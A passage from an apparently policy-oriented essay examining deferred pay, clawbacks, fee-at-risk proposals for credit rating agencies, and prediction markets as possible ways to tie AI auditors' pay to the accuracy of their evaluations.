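The PRA expects other rules to make up for this. Banks should not pay out a deferred award while its holder is under investigation, and they may cut a banker's other unpaid bonuses, including those for different years. They can also claw back bonuses they have already paid. Rules that the regulators introduced in 2015 and later extended allow this for at least seven years after the award, and for up to ten if a senior manager is under investigation.

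Recovering paid money is slower than cancelling unpaid money, as the American bank Wells Fargo found after its staff opened accounts customers had not asked for. In September 2016, within three weeks of the regulators' fine, its chief executive John Stumpf gave up about $41 million in shares that the bank had not yet released. It took the board until April 2017 and a six-month investigation to claw back another $28 million he had already received.

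### Why the UK shortened the wait

The regulators cut the period partly to make London more competitive. Most other countries with such rules require shorter waits, and banks said the UK's longer wait made it hard to recruit. Slaughter and May's *More risk, more reward* quotes Rachel Reeves, the finance minister, complaining that post-crisis rules had made the UK "an international outlier on deferral arrangements". Only 20 organisations or individuals responded to the consultation, and they strongly supported the changes.

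The PRA also believed that longer deferral had led banks to pay a larger share in fixed salary, according to JD Supra's *UK Regulators Propose Shake-up to Bank Remuneration Rules*. If so, a rule meant to increase the share of pay at risk had partly reduced it. In Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp's model of pay regulation, this can happen when managers have good job offers elsewhere.

A European Union cap on bonuses could by itself explain much of the growth in fixed pay that the PRA attributes to deferral, so banks may not reverse that growth now that deferral periods are shorter. The cap, which in most cases limited bonuses to twice salary, was in force over much of the same period, and the UK removed it only in 2023. In *Compensation Regulation in Banking*, Colonnello, Koetter and Wagner (2023) found that banks made up for bonuses lost to the cap with higher fixed pay. They also found that more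 executives left, mainly chief executives of poorly performing banks, and saw no sign that banks took less risk.

Kleymenova and Tuna (2021), in *Regulation of Compensation and Systemic Risk*, examined the pay code that UK regulators introduced after the financial crisis. UK banks became less risky and contributed less to risk in the financial system, relative to companies that the code did not cover. But more of their chief executives left without being forced out. Capital requirements and supervision also became stricter after 2008, and a comparison with other companies can only partly remove the effects of those changes. The study still supports deferral better than anything in the American record, because it concerns risk itself and not only the accuracy of accounts.

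American executives reacted differently to the SEC's rule. Dambra and colleagues found no rise in chief executives' pay and no retreat from performance bonuses, which surprised Schonberger. This may be because the rule costs executives so little. There were eight recoveries in 2025 among more than 5,300 companies, or about one for every 660 companies. If each came to $600,000, as at Macy's, the executives of an average company would together expect to repay about $900 a year. UK bankers, by contrast, had to wait for their money every year whether or not anything went wrong.

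### Assessors on the same terms

Executives and bankers cause the outcomes that determine their pay. A finance chief can prevent a restatement by keeping accurate accounts, and a banker can turn down a reckless loan. An AI auditor can only find and report a fault. The developer decides whether to repair it and when to release the model, and outsiders decide whether to attack the model. An auditor whose pay depends on the absence of incidents therefore bears much more risk from other people's conduct, and will either charge for that risk or refuse it. The auditor fully controls whether its own report is accurate, so the closest equivalent to a restatement would be a finding that the report was wrong, for example that it listed tests nobody had run.

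In the American system, the company largely controls whether a clawback is triggered. Its managers classify the error and its board decides whether anyone was overpaid, which may be one reason recoveries are so rare. But a listed company also has an outside financial auditor, who can insist on a correction that the executives would rather avoid. An AI auditor with part of its fee at stake would share the developer's interest in calling an incident minor. Even under plain deferral, where the developer would keep the unpaid fee if the incident were classed as serious, that saving is tiny compared with what it would lose by admitting that its model was unsafe. Someone other than the auditor or the developer would therefore have to classify the incident.

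**Substitution** would be harder to notice in an audit than in a company's accounts, where researchers could see research budgets fall. Suppose an auditor has 1,000 hours for a model and its contract names cyberattacks and biological weapons as triggers. The auditor has good reason to move hours to those risks from testing whether the model deceives its users, and its report might still describe both sets of tests as adequate. To check for this, a customer could ask how the auditor divided its time before and after the contract took effect. Careful auditors might also show the kind of caution that Babenko and colleagues found among executives and decline the riskiest developers, who would then have to rely on whoever was willing to take them.

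**The extra pay staff want in return** depends on how often they expect to lose money and how long they have to wait for it. A contract that almost never takes pay back, like the SEC's rule so far, may need no extra pay, but it also gives assessors little reason to work harder. Deferring a large share of pay for a long time would be expensive when evaluators could move to an AI developer. Their employers might respond as banks apparently did, by raising salaries and cutting bonuses, which would make less of the evaluators' pay depend on whether they were right.

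Banks also offer buy-outs, which replace the deferred pay that recruits give up by leaving their old employers. The UK has specific rules for these, because a banker who expects a buy-out has less reason to fear losing the old bonus. An AI assessor's new employer could easily be a developer whose models the assessor had just evaluated. A buy-out would then let that developer replace pay that was supposed to depend on the evaluation being right.

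## Credit rating agencies: plans to tie fees to accuracy, and the reforms made instead

Credit rating agencies resemble AI auditors more closely than executives or bankers do. The agencies are private firms, usually paid by the borrowers they judge, and their judgements concern events that may be years away. A rating expresses how likely a borrower is to default, or fail to make a promised payment. S&P and Fitch grade bonds from AAA down to D, and Moody's uses a similar scale. Bonds rated BBB− or better are investment grade, and the rest are speculative grade, or junk. Regulators limit how much junk many banks, insurers and pension funds may hold, so a rating can determine whether a bond finds buyers.

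Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit rating agencies gave their highest rating, AAA, to thousands of securities built from risky mortgages. *Incentivizing Credit Rating Agencies under the Issuer Pay Model* (Rhee, 2014) reports that in 2006 Moody's gave AAA ratings to 30 mortgage-related securities a day and later downgraded 83 percent of them. Several academics responded with plans to tie the agencies' fees to accuracy, but Congress increased the agencies' legal liability instead.

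### Who pays, and who wants a high rating

S&P once sold its ratings to investors. Photocopiers made it easy for investors to share them without paying, and in 1974 S&P began to charge the companies that issued the bonds, as Moody's had done since 1970. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds before and after 1974. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. Once S&P charged them too, its ratings rose to match Moody's, mainly for bonds that brought larger fees or were of lower quality. Because both agencies rated the same bonds, a change in the economy cannot easily explain the result.

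Strobl and Xia (2012) similarly compared S&P's ratings with those of Egan-Jones, a small agency that charges investors. The gap between the two agencies' ratings was wider for companies that S&P had more reason to please.

Becker and Milbourn (2011) found that Moody's and S&P's ratings became less accurate in industries where competition from Fitch increased. They argue that an agency with strong rivals expects lower future profits and so has less to lose by damaging its reputation. In Kashyap and Kovrijnykh's model, competition also reduces agencies' effort.

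Calomiris (2009), in *The Debasement of Ratings*, argues that fund managers wanted inflated ratings and that critics are wrong to blame a different customer. Inflated ratings let fund managers buy high-yielding securities that regulation would otherwise have kept out of their portfolios. His best evidence concerns collateralized debt obligations (CDOs), which banks assembled from other debts, including unsold pieces of mortgage securities. According to Moody's own figures for December 2005, CDO securities rated Baa, its equivalent of BBB, had a five-year default risk of 20 percent, compared with 2 percent for corporate bonds with the same rating. Investors had access to these figures, yet sales of CDOs roughly doubled the following year, to about $500 billion. When one agency warned a large investor about a deal, the investor replied, "we have to put our money to work."

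The historical comparisons show that who pays for ratings affects them, at least for corporate bonds. But fund managers were investing other people's money, so charging them for ratings would not necessarily have made the ratings stricter. This is the main argument for tying fees to accuracy, whoever pays them.

### Four plans

Calomiris and Hunt both proposed taking money back from agencies whose ratings proved poor, Hunt in *Credit Rating Agencies and the "Worldwide Credit Crisis"* (2009). In 2010, Yair Listokin and Benjamin Taibleson suggested that agencies be paid in the debt they rate. *On Duopoly and Compensation Games in the Credit Rating Industry* (Rhee 2014) describes their idea and proposes another, a compulsory contest between the three largest agencies.

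| Plan | Trigger | Amount at risk | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunt | Ratings of a new type of security prove worse than a set standard, and the agency gave no warning | All profit from those ratings | Several checks, for example after six months, one year and two years |
| Listokin and Taibleson | The rated debt loses value or defaults | The part of the fee paid in that debt | As long as the agency must hold the debt |
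| Calomiris | The agency persistently understates the risk of a type of security | Fees already earned, or several months of official recognition | Long enough to rule out bad luck |
| Rhee | A rival's ratings are more accurate | 5 percent of revenue | A contest every few years |

Hunt limits his plan to new products because he thinks reputation cannot protect investors there. An agency that has never rated CDOs has no reputation in that market, so it has little to lose by rating them badly. Waiting until it had learned to rate them well would be expensive, because at a discount rate of 11 to 12 percent, the first seven or so years of fees are worth as much to an agency as all the fees that would come afterwards.

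Under Hunt's plan, which he calls "disclose or disgorge", an agency that doubts its methods can still sell the rating and keep the profits if it discloses at the time that the rating is low quality. A court or regulator would look only at how the ratings performed, and would not have to decide whether the agency meant to deceive anyone. If the agency might be unable to repay its profits, the regulator could hold them in escrow.

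Calomiris would first require each agency to attach a probability of default and an expected loss to each letter grade. Agencies already produce such estimates. If the grades carry no numbers, an agency can deny that its BBB rating meant any particular figure, such as 2 percent. Each agency would also have to set aside some of its fees as a bond, so that the money would be available if the regulator claimed it.

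### Telling bad ratings from bad luck

Hunt suggests two tests. The first uses the accuracy ratio, which measures how well an agency ranks securities by risk. The ratio is 100 percent if all defaults occur among the lowest-rated securities and 0 if they are unrelated to the ratings. Moody's one-year ratio for securities built from pools of loans fell from about 90 percent in mid-2007 to 77 percent six months later. The second compares default rates. If 0.01 percent of AAA corporate bonds default each year, with a standard deviation of 0.002 percentage points, then a new product rated AAA should have a yearly default rate between 0.006 and 0.014 percent.

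Both tests need many defaults, and the defaults must be reasonably independent. Suppose an agency rates 100 mortgage securities and gives each a 2 percent chance of default within five years. If the securities are independent, about two should default, and 20 defaults would be overwhelming evidence against the agency. But if they all depend on house prices, so that either all of them default or none do, an agency that says 2 percent when the true chance is 20 percent will see no defaults four times out of five. If prices crash, all 100 securities will default, but this would also happen one time in 50 to an agency whose 2 percent estimate was correct.

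Under Calomiris's plan, a regulator could hardly punish the agency on that evidence, because the plan requires a very high level of statistical confidence that the error was intentional. Hunt acknowledges that a regulator would have to decide whether an agency had been careless or unlucky, and leaves the choice of statistical test open. A general downturn distorts the accuracy ratio less than it distorts a comparison of default rates, because an agency can still rank securities correctly when more of them fail than it expected.

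Rhee's contest largely avoids the problem. Of 62,496 bond issues in the United States between 1976 and 2006, 98.2 percent had ratings from at least two agencies. A crash would hurt all the agencies' records, but the one that had given lower ratings to the bonds that defaulted would win. But a contest always has a winner, so if all three agencies overlooked the same danger, the least mistaken would still collect the prize.

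### How much the agencies would have had to lose

An agency typically charges 0.07 to 0.12 percent of the value of a complex security, or $700,000 to $1.2 million on a $1 billion deal. The losses from a bad rating can be hundreds of times larger than the fee, but Hunt would take back only the agency's profit. He argues that agencies would be reluctant to rate anything difficult if they might have to pay for investors' losses, and that limiting the penalty answers the complaint that agencies would become insurers.

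But an agency that might escape detection could still profit from careless ratings, and Hunt accepts that regulators may need to demand a multiple of the profit when enforcement is imperfect. With a 50 percent chance of detection, they would have to demand more than twice the profit.

Payment in rated debt has a similar weakness. Suppose an agency takes its $500,000 fee for rating a CDO in the CDO's own securities. It knows the securities have a 20 percent chance of default, although its rating implies 2 percent. If default would make them worthless, they are still worth about $400,000 to the agency on average, before interest. The agency would earn nothing if it gave a strict rating and the issuer went to a rival.

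Rhee, drawing partly on Coffee's *Ratings Reform* (2011), adds practical objections. The plan does nothing if the agency can sell the debt immediately. The agency could also hedge by buying a contract that pays out if the debt defaults, so the rules would have to ban both. An agency that has to keep the debt may also run short of cash, since Moody's had $1.65 billion of expenses in 2012, mostly in cash. This last objection is the easiest to meet. Moody's rating business made an operating profit of 48 percent of revenue that year, so it could have taken part of its fees in debt and still paid its staff.

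Rhee's contest puts more money at stake than the 5 percent contribution suggests. Given the revenues he reports, Moody's and S&P would each contribute about $98 million a year and Fitch about $34 million, for a pool of $230 million. (S&P had slightly more revenue than Moody's, but its contribution cannot exceed that of the second-largest agency.) If Moody's won, it would collect the whole pool and gain $132 million. If Fitch won, it would receive three times its own contribution, about $102 million, and the more accurate of the two larger agencies would get the other $128 million. The large agencies could afford to lose, since $98 million was about a tenth of the operating profit Moody's made from ratings.

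The contest would have less effect on whether an agency stays in a line of business. Rhee argues that no agency would abandon complex securities to improve its chances in the contest, because it would give up 95 percent of the fees from a very profitable business to win a share of the other 5 percent. For the same reason, the contest would not have led an agency in 2006 to insist on strict ratings and lose its mortgage business. The contest would work best where an agency loses little business by being strict, for example when it monitors bonds it has already rated.

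### Over-caution, copying and collusion

An agency that loses money only when its ratings prove too high can protect itself by rating everything lower. Calomiris's plan has this flaw because it penalises inflated ratings but not overly harsh ones. Paying an agency in the debt it rates can also reward harshness. If a low rating lowers the debt's price and the agency's fixed fee is converted into debt at that price, the agency receives more debt and gains when the debt proves safer than the rating implied.

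Two of the plans deal with this. Hunt's comparison of default rates counts a product as badly rated if it defaults much more or much less often than its rating implies. Rhee would judge agencies on the size of their errors, regardless of direction, and would also give credit for timely changes, since a downgrade just before bankruptcy is of little use to investors. A regulator can identify false alarms about bonds because bonds with low ratings still trade and still repay or default. If a developer shelves an AI model after a warning, nobody can observe whether the warning was a false alarm.

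Agencies might also copy one another. In a contest, the leader can protect its position by matching its rivals' ratings, while an agency that is behind has reason to gamble on unusual ones. The three agencies might also agree to take turns winning. Rhee replies that each agency has more than a thousand analysts and supervisors, whose committees make thousands of separate decisions, so managers could not arrange the results without giving an order that someone would discover. This is a fair answer to the worry about collusion, but it is less convincing about copying, which needs no agreement because ratings are public.

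Rhee argues that the contests can work even if no formula identifies the best agency with certainty, because errors should average out over repeated contests and agencies will try harder as long as accuracy improves their chances of winning. The argument is plausible for ordinary bonds, given that about 2.8 million ratings were outstanding in 2011. It is doubtful for new products, which have few ratings and whose defaults may all come in one crisis.

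### Why no plan took effect

None of the four plans appears to have taken effect anywhere by late 2026, and issuers still pay for most ratings. The agencies could have offered such guarantees voluntarily. Hunt suggests they did not because accuracy may not be what brings them business, because no single investor can demand a guarantee on behalf of all the others, or because they faced too little competition.

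A regulator would have needed new powers, because Congress's 2006 law on rating agencies forbids the SEC from regulating "the substance of credit ratings" or the methods behind them. Rhee expected the agencies to fight any threat to money they had already earned, with support from investment banks and from issuers, who borrow more cheaply when ratings are high. Some investors also preferred lenient ratings, though Rhee thought long-term holders such as insurers might support reform.

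Congress came closer to changing who selects the agency. Senator Al Franken proposed having a government-appointed body choose the first agency to rate each complex security. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required only a study, which Schmid describes in *Rebuilding the Fallen House of Cards*, and gave the SEC authority to introduce such a system later. The SEC has not done so. Random assignment, one version of the idea, worked well in the Gujarat pollution experiment, but the auditors there also faced back-checks. Coffee objects that random assignment alone gives agencies little reason to compete on quality.

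Even the reforms Congress ordered came slowly. *Downgrading Rating Agency Reform* (Manns, 2013) cites a report that the SEC conceded in 2012 that it had no idea when it would finish writing the rules Dodd-Frank required. Bradshaw (2021) reviewed the SEC's Office of Credit Ratings as of January 2020 and found that the rating agencies still had quasi-governmental power. Bradshaw argued that lawsuits would have to deter misconduct if official oversight remained ineffective.

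### What agencies did when legal risk rose

Courts had often treated ratings as opinions protected by the First Amendment, so investors who sued usually had to show that an agency knew a rating was false or recklessly ignored the truth. Dodd-Frank lowered this barrier by letting a suit proceed if the investor showed that the agency had knowingly or recklessly failed to make a reasonable investigation. It also let the SEC suspend or revoke an agency's official status for a particular class of securities if the agency lacked the resources to rate them with integrity.

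Another section of the act made agencies liable as experts for errors in registration statements, the documents that companies file before selling securities to the public. This liability applies only to experts who consent to being named, and the agencies refused. Companies selling ordinary bonds could leave the ratings out of their filings, but SEC rules required sellers of asset-backed securities, which are backed by pools of car loans, mortgages and other debts, to disclose them. The market for new asset-backed securities froze, and the SEC suspended the liability provision for those products, though not for corporate bonds.

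The agencies' refusal was understandable. Rhee points out that a single lawsuit could lead to a judgment of a billion dollars or more, and that the agencies could not buy protection because insuring a bond against default costs far more than they earn for rating it. But because they refused, a rule meant to make ratings more reliable removed them from the documents investors were supposed to rely on.

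Lawsuits over pre-crisis ratings eventually cost the agencies money. When the US government sued S&P in February 2013, its parent company's shares fell 23 percent between the Friday before the suit and the following Tuesday. Shares in Moody's, which the government had not sued, fell 19 percent. S&P settled with federal and state authorities in 2015 for about $1.4 billion, roughly two-thirds of its 2012 revenue from ratings. Moody's settled in 2017 for about $864 million. These payments came about a decade after the ratings, and the shareholders who bore them were not necessarily the ones who had profited.

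### Lower ratings that told investors less

Dimitrov, Palia and Tang (2015), in *Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings*, tested whether the new legal risk improved ratings. They examined 26,625 rating announcements for the corporate bonds of American non-financial companies between January 2006 and May 2012. About 8,000 of these came after the act passed in July 2010.

Greater liability could have made agencies more careful and their ratings more accurate. But investors are much more likely to sue over a rating that proves too high than one that proves too low, so agencies might instead have lowered their ratings. Investors would then have learned less from a downgrade.

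The results fit the second explanation better. Among companies with similar finances, the odds that a bond had a junk rating were 1.19 times as high after the act as before. The odds of a false warning, meaning a junk rating for a bond that did not default within a year, were 1.84 times as high. For an average bond, the probability of a false warning rose by 14 percentage points. Investors also reacted less to downgrades, while their reaction to upgrades hardly changed.

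| Average price change around a downgrade | Before the act | After the act |
|---|---|---|
| Bonds, all industries | −1.02% | −0.65% |
| Bonds, industries where Fitch was weakest | −1.49% | −0.40% |
| Shares, all industries | −2.46% | −1.25% |

The effects were strongest where Fitch had its smallest market share. There, the odds of a junk rating more than doubled and the odds of a false warning rose about eightfold. Following Becker and Milbourn, Dimitrov and colleagues take this as a sign that Moody's and S&P became cautious to protect their reputations where these were most valuable.

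The simple averages move in the opposite direction from these findings. The typical rating improved from BB+ to BBB−, and false warnings fell from 45 to 39 percent of announcements. The economy was recovering, so the conclusion that agencies became stricter depends on how well the statistical model accounts for companies' improving finances. Dimitrov and colleagues tried other economic controls. They also checked the 2001 recession for a similar pattern and found none in the industries where Fitch was weak.

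The measure of false warnings is also crude. Most junk bonds do not default within a year even when their ratings are right, so nearly every lower rating counts as a false warning. Using a two-year period and looking only at bonds rated B+ or lower gave similar results, but many of those bonds survive two years even when rated correctly. The change in investors' reactions is better evidence that downgrades had become less informative, though for shares it was significant only at the 10 percent level.

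Another part of Dodd-Frank may explain some of that change. The act ended an exemption that had let companies give rating agencies private information without publishing it. Oxford Law Blogs' *Revision of Regulation FD under the Dodd-Frank Act* (2017) describes a study which found that agencies then became more likely to downgrade companies after earnings announcements. The researchers concluded that downgrades had become less timely, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Dodd-Frank's Revision to Reg FD Affects the Timing of Credit Rating Issuance* (2017). Investors would react less to a downgrade that followed public bad news, whether or not the agency feared lawsuits.

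Evidence from government bonds suggests that agencies did not lower their ratings across the board after the Dodd-Frank Act. *The Impact of Dodd-Frank* (2018) examined S&P's ratings of US state governments from 2004 to 2014. After the act, a state bond was 2.7 times as likely to get a higher rating, S&P made fewer downgrades, and there was no sign that its ratings became less accurate. But states almost never default, so S&P faced little risk of a lawsuit over a rating that was too high, and the data contain few defaults that could reveal such a rating.

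*The Effect of Changes in Legal Liability* (2022), a later study of how agencies use companies' accounts, supports the idea of one-sided caution. It found that after the act, agencies waited for more quarters of favourable financial results before upgrading a company. This can prevent mistakes, but it also leaves some borrowers with ratings that are too low.

Together, the studies indicate that over-caution is a real risk for corporate ratings, though its size is uncertain. They provide little evidence on complex securities, which had caused most of the trouble. Dimitrov and colleagues left these out because that market had changed too much after 2008 for them to isolate the effect of the act.

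### Where the comparison with AI fails

A bond contract states what the borrower owes and when, so a missed payment has a date and there is rarely much dispute about whether the borrower defaulted. Once the bond matures and the borrower repays it, the borrower can no longer default on it. An AI model has no maturity date, and investigators may disagree about what caused an incident.

The agencies also have far more results to learn from than AI auditors do. If Baa corporate bonds default at a rate of 2 percent over five years, an agency that rates 5,000 of them can expect about 100 defaults. An auditor that examines ten AI models a year may see no serious failure in a decade. Data on highly rated bonds can still be thin. In Dimitrov and colleagues' sample, no bond defaulted within a year of an investment-grade rating, so the sample contained false alarms but no false passes.

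Rhee's contest depends on several agencies rating the same bonds. An equivalent for AI would need at least two auditors to examine each model, and some way to score them before a disaster occurred. Hunt's plan fits AI better in one respect, because a new frontier model resembles a new financial product. Good work on earlier models may not show that an auditor understands the latest one, and Hunt's disclosure option would let the auditor admit this and still get paid. But his plan uses default statistics to judge those who gave no such warning, and AI has no comparable data.

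The agencies' response to Dodd-Frank may apply more easily to AI auditors, because it did not depend on frequent defaults. The agencies faced a large, uncertain liability for one kind of mistake, so they kept their ratings out of the documents that would have exposed them to that liability. If a law made AI auditors liable for any conclusion a developer quoted in a public filing, the auditors could also refuse to be quoted, and the public would learn less about the audit than before.

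## Market prices on distant events

Traders in a prediction market stake money on whether an event will happen. The exchange holds the stakes until the event is settled, then pays the winners. Traders volunteer for the kind of financial risk that rating agencies avoided when they refused to be named in filings that could have cost them money. This is outcome-contingent pay with the money in escrow, and it needs no client or employer. Someone who understood AI risk better than other traders could profit from that knowledge. *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays* (2026) reports that the two largest exchanges, Kalshi and Polymarket, passed $150 billion in total trading in April 2026.

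### What a ten-year wait does to a price

A typical contract pays $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. The exchange pairs a trader who buys "yes" for 30 cents with one who buys "no" for 70 cents, and the two stakes make up the $1 that the winner collects. Buying "no" is therefore the same as selling "yes". A trader who thinks the event has a 40 percent chance expects to make 10 cents by buying "yes" at 30 cents, and such traders keep buying until the price approaches their estimate. This is why people read a 30-cent price as a 30 percent probability.

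That reading leaves out the wait for payment. *Do Prediction Markets Produce Well-Calibrated Probability Forecasts?* (Page and Clemen, 2013) added this wait to a standard model of these markets. Suppose an event has a 5 percent chance of happening by year ten and every trader knows it. Money earns 4 percent a year elsewhere, and the exchange pays no interest on stakes. A dollar saved today grows to $1.48 in ten years (1.04¹⁰), so a dollar due in ten years is worth 68 cents today (1/1.48).

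- A "yes" has a 5 percent chance of paying that dollar, so a buyer will pay at most 0.05/1.48, or 3.4 cents.
- A "no" has a 95 percent chance of paying it and is worth 0.95/1.48, or 64 cents. Someone who sells "yes" has to put up the price of a "no", and therefore profits only if "yes" costs more than about 36 cents.

Any price between 3.4 and 36 cents can persist, because nobody who knows the true odds gains by trading against it. A price of 20 cents, for example, would imply four times the true risk. But even a trader who was certain that the event would never happen would earn more from a savings account than from selling at any price below 32 cents.

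Traders can also sell contracts early, which the model leaves out. If they expect others to correct the price within a year, their profit only has to exceed one year's interest. But someone has to hold each contract to the end, and a trader who buys in year five still has to wait five years for it to settle.

A long wait for settlement tends to push prices towards 50 cents. Betting against an unlikely event priced at 20 cents ties up 80 cents per contract, while betting on it ties up only 20. Traders who think the price is too high therefore have more reason to stay out than those who think it is too low, so the market will probably overstate the risk of a rare disaster.

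Paying interest on stakes closes the gap. If a 5-cent "yes" stake and a 95-cent "no" stake both earn 4 percent a year, they grow to $1.48 together, and the winner collects all of it. The buyer expects 5 percent of $1.48, or 7.4 cents, which is what 5 cents would have become in savings. The seller also expects to do as well as in savings, so both are willing to trade at 5 cents. This works only if the interest matches what traders could earn elsewhere. For those who could earn 10 percent a year, 4 percent on stakes still leaves a gap from about 3 to 46 cents.

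### How accurate long-dated prices have been

Page and Clemen tested their model on 1,787 markets at Intrade, an exchange that has since closed. Events priced at 20 cents happened about 15 percent of the time, and events priced at 80 cents about 87 percent. In political markets the figures were 11 and 93 percent. Prices were more biased when a market had more than 100 days left. But the longest market ran for 649 days, so the data don't cover events ten years away.

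*Prediction market accuracy in the long run* (Berg, Nelson and Rietz, 2008) compared a University of Iowa market with 964 polls from five US presidential elections. The market was closer to the final result 74 percent of the time, and it beat the polls in every election when more than 100 days remained. However, a poll measures how people would vote today, so it is a weak benchmark months before an election. The Iowa contracts also predicted vote shares, so their accuracy is little evidence of how well markets price unlikely events.

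The largest recent study, Le's *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026), examined 353 million trades on Kalshi and Polymarket. Le estimated how much prices at different times before settlement differed from how often the events happened. The table applies the Kalshi estimates to a price of 20 cents and leaves out a separate correction for any general lean towards "yes" or "no".

| Subject | Implied chance, one to two days before | Implied chance, more than a month before |
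|---|---|---|
| Politics | 11% | 8% |
| Sports | 18% | 8% |
| Cryptocurrency | 16% | 13% |
| Finance | 24% | 16% |
| Weather | 21% | 13% |
| Entertainment | 24% | 21% |

In every subject, events priced at 20 cents happened less often when the price was recorded more than a month ahead. The cost of waiting may not be the only reason, because traders also know less about distant events. In *When Certainty Is Not Worth It*, Gebele and Matthes (2026) tried to separate the two by studying Polymarket contracts in which one side had stayed at 90 cents or more for a week. Traders had little doubt about these results, so most of the gap between the price and a dollar reflected the wait. Adjusting for the wait removed 48 to 88 percent of the link between time and apparent error. The true share could be lower, because the study excluded contracts whose prices later reversed sharply, and traders may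 have been right to doubt some of those.

### Four cents on the Second Coming

In 2025 traders on Polymarket staked $3.3 million on whether Jesus Christ would return that year. For months a "no" share cost about 96 cents, which implied a 4 percent chance that he would. Betting against his return earned 5.5 percent a year, according to Bloomberg's *Bet Against Christ’s Return Pays 5.5% Annual Gain on Polymarket* (2026). That is a little better than a savings account, but at a slightly later price a trader had to tie up $971,000 to earn $29,000, according to Protos' *Why Polymarket users are betting that Jesus Christ will return*.

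The motive for buying "yes" is less obvious. In *Will Jesus Christ return in an election year?*, Neyman (2025) favours Polymarket trader Jesse Richardson's explanation that buyers may have hoped to resell at a higher price once holders of "no" wanted their cash back for other bets. Cash is especially valuable to traders in an election year. In June 2024, Polymarket gave the Democrats a 6.5 percent chance of winning Kentucky, when Neyman thought the true figure was about 1 percent. Traders were passing up a fairly safe return of 16 percent a year to keep their money available.

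The price of a bet on Christ's return before 2027 rose from about 2.5 cents to 4.7 cents in February 2026. A second market had opened on whether that price would go above 5 cents, and it drew more than $665,000 in trades, according to InGame. Gizmodo's *Checking in on Polymarket* reports the lawyer Ted Frank's explanation that traders were pushing up the first price to win the second bet. A price of 4 cents on an AI disaster could have similar causes, so it would be poor evidence that anyone thought the risk was 4 percent.

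### Interest on Kalshi and Polymarket

Kalshi began paying interest on cash and open positions in October 2024, at 4.05 percent. It now pays 3.50 percent to American customers with an average balance of at least $250. Polymarket introduced a 4 percent reward in September 2025 to "keep long-term pricing accurate". As of March 2026, Polymarket paid it on only 13 events, all concerning elections, national leaders or the war in Ukraine. None was about AI, and none ran beyond the 2028 US election cycle.

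Maresca (2026), in *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?*, says that too few long markets have settled since then to measure the effect of interest. Maresca instead simulated 400 markets, each with ten AI traders who could also invest elsewhere. Lengthening the wait from four days to two years increased the average pricing error by 0.72 percentage points, and interest removed 83 percent of that increase. The effect on participation was much larger. The traders put 75 percent of their wealth into four-day markets. They put 17 percent into two-year markets that paid no interest and 62 percent into two-year markets that did.

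The simulated error is far smaller than the one Page and Clemen found in real markets. This may be because Maresca's traders had equally good information at both horizons, or because AI traders behave differently from people. Intrade's long-dated prices remained biased even though it paid bank interest on balances above $20,000. Page and Clemen suggest that skilled traders could earn much more by using the same money for several short bets in a row.

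Some distant events are heavily traded. By August 2026, trading on the 2028 Democratic presidential nomination had reached nearly $1.3 billion on Polymarket and $194 million on Kalshi (Evans, 2026, *AOC and Ossoff Overtake Newsom in 2028 Democratic Presidential Nominee Prediction Markets*). Both exchanges pay interest on these contracts, but presidential politics would probably be popular with traders without it.

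Markets in less popular contracts can be very thin. Quantcha's *How the Seahawks Exposed Polymarket's Long-Term Problem* compares two contracts on Polymarket. It took about $600,000 to move the price of JD Vance winning the 2028 election by a tenth of a percentage point, while $30,000 was enough to buy every "no" on offer in a contract on the Seattle Seahawks winning the next Super Bowl, which earned holders no interest. If a market on the safety of one company's AI model were this thin, the developer could move the price in its favor for less than the cost of an audit.

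### A stake that grew while it waited

Long Bets, a project of the Long Now Foundation, handles long waits by collecting both stakes at the start and giving the full amount to a charity the winner chooses. In its best-known bet, Warren Buffett wagered that an S&P 500 index fund would beat five funds of hedge funds over the ten years from January 2008. The asset manager Protégé Partners chose the five funds and took the other side.

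Buffett and Protégé each spent about $318,000 on US Treasury bonds that would together be worth $1 million at the end of 2017. By late 2012 the bonds had risen to about 96 percent of their final value, so they would return less than 1 percent a year from then on. The two sides agreed to sell them and buy shares in Berkshire Hathaway, Buffett's own company. The index fund gained 126 percent over the decade and the five funds averaged 36 percent, so Buffett won. His charity, Girls Inc. of Omaha, received $2.2 million, as he told Berkshire's shareholders in 2018.

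The stakes grew by about 13 percent a year, slightly more than the 12 percent annual rate the auditor in the contract theory example used to discount its withheld pay. The shares could also have fallen. An escrow agreement for an auditor would need to settle in advance how to invest the money, who bears any loss and who keeps the growth. Long Bets gives the winnings to charity and so rewards people with reputation and the pleasure of giving, whereas an evaluator needs money to pay its staff.

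The Buffett bet was also easy to judge, because funds publish their returns. AI bets need more elaborate rules. In 2002 the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor and the inventor Ray Kurzweil bet $10,000 each, also through Long Bets, on whether a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. To pass, a computer must convince people in conversation that it is human. Under their rules, three judges interview the computer and three human participants for two hours each. Chatbots have since fooled people in five-minute tests, which are too short to settle the bet.

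Loosely worded contracts leave more room for dispute. If a contract paid out when a company announced that it had built artificial general intelligence, the result would depend on how the company used the term. On Polymarket, anyone can propose a result, and it becomes final after two hours if nobody disputes it. Disputed cases can go to a vote among holders of a digital token called UMA, who may have no expertise in AI.

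### When nobody can collect

The price of an ordinary contract on human extinction cannot show how likely traders think extinction is, however much interest the contract pays. A "yes" pays only if nobody is alive to collect, so it is worthless except to someone who hopes to resell it. Holders of "no" are paid in every outcome where anyone can be paid. The price of "yes" should therefore be close to zero whether traders think the risk is 1 percent or 50 percent, apart from distortions caused by the wait for payment.

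The economist Bryan Caplan and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky avoided this problem by paying out their bet in advance. Caplan, who doubts that AI will destroy humanity, paid Yudkowsky $100 in January 2017, so Yudkowsky can spend the money before the catastrophe he fears. If AI has not ended the world by 1 January 2030, Yudkowsky owes Caplan $200, adjusted for inflation.

In effect, the bet is a 13-year loan at 5.5 percent above inflation, which Yudkowsky need not repay if the world ends. The probability of catastrophe it implies therefore depends on what the two men could earn elsewhere. If both could earn 2 percent above inflation, the bet is fair at a 35 percent risk, because $100 would grow to $129, and a 65 percent chance of $200 is worth about the same. If they could earn 4 percent, it is fair at a 17 percent risk. Someone paying 20 percent interest on a credit card would have reason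 to take Yudkowsky's side even if they saw no risk of catastrophe.

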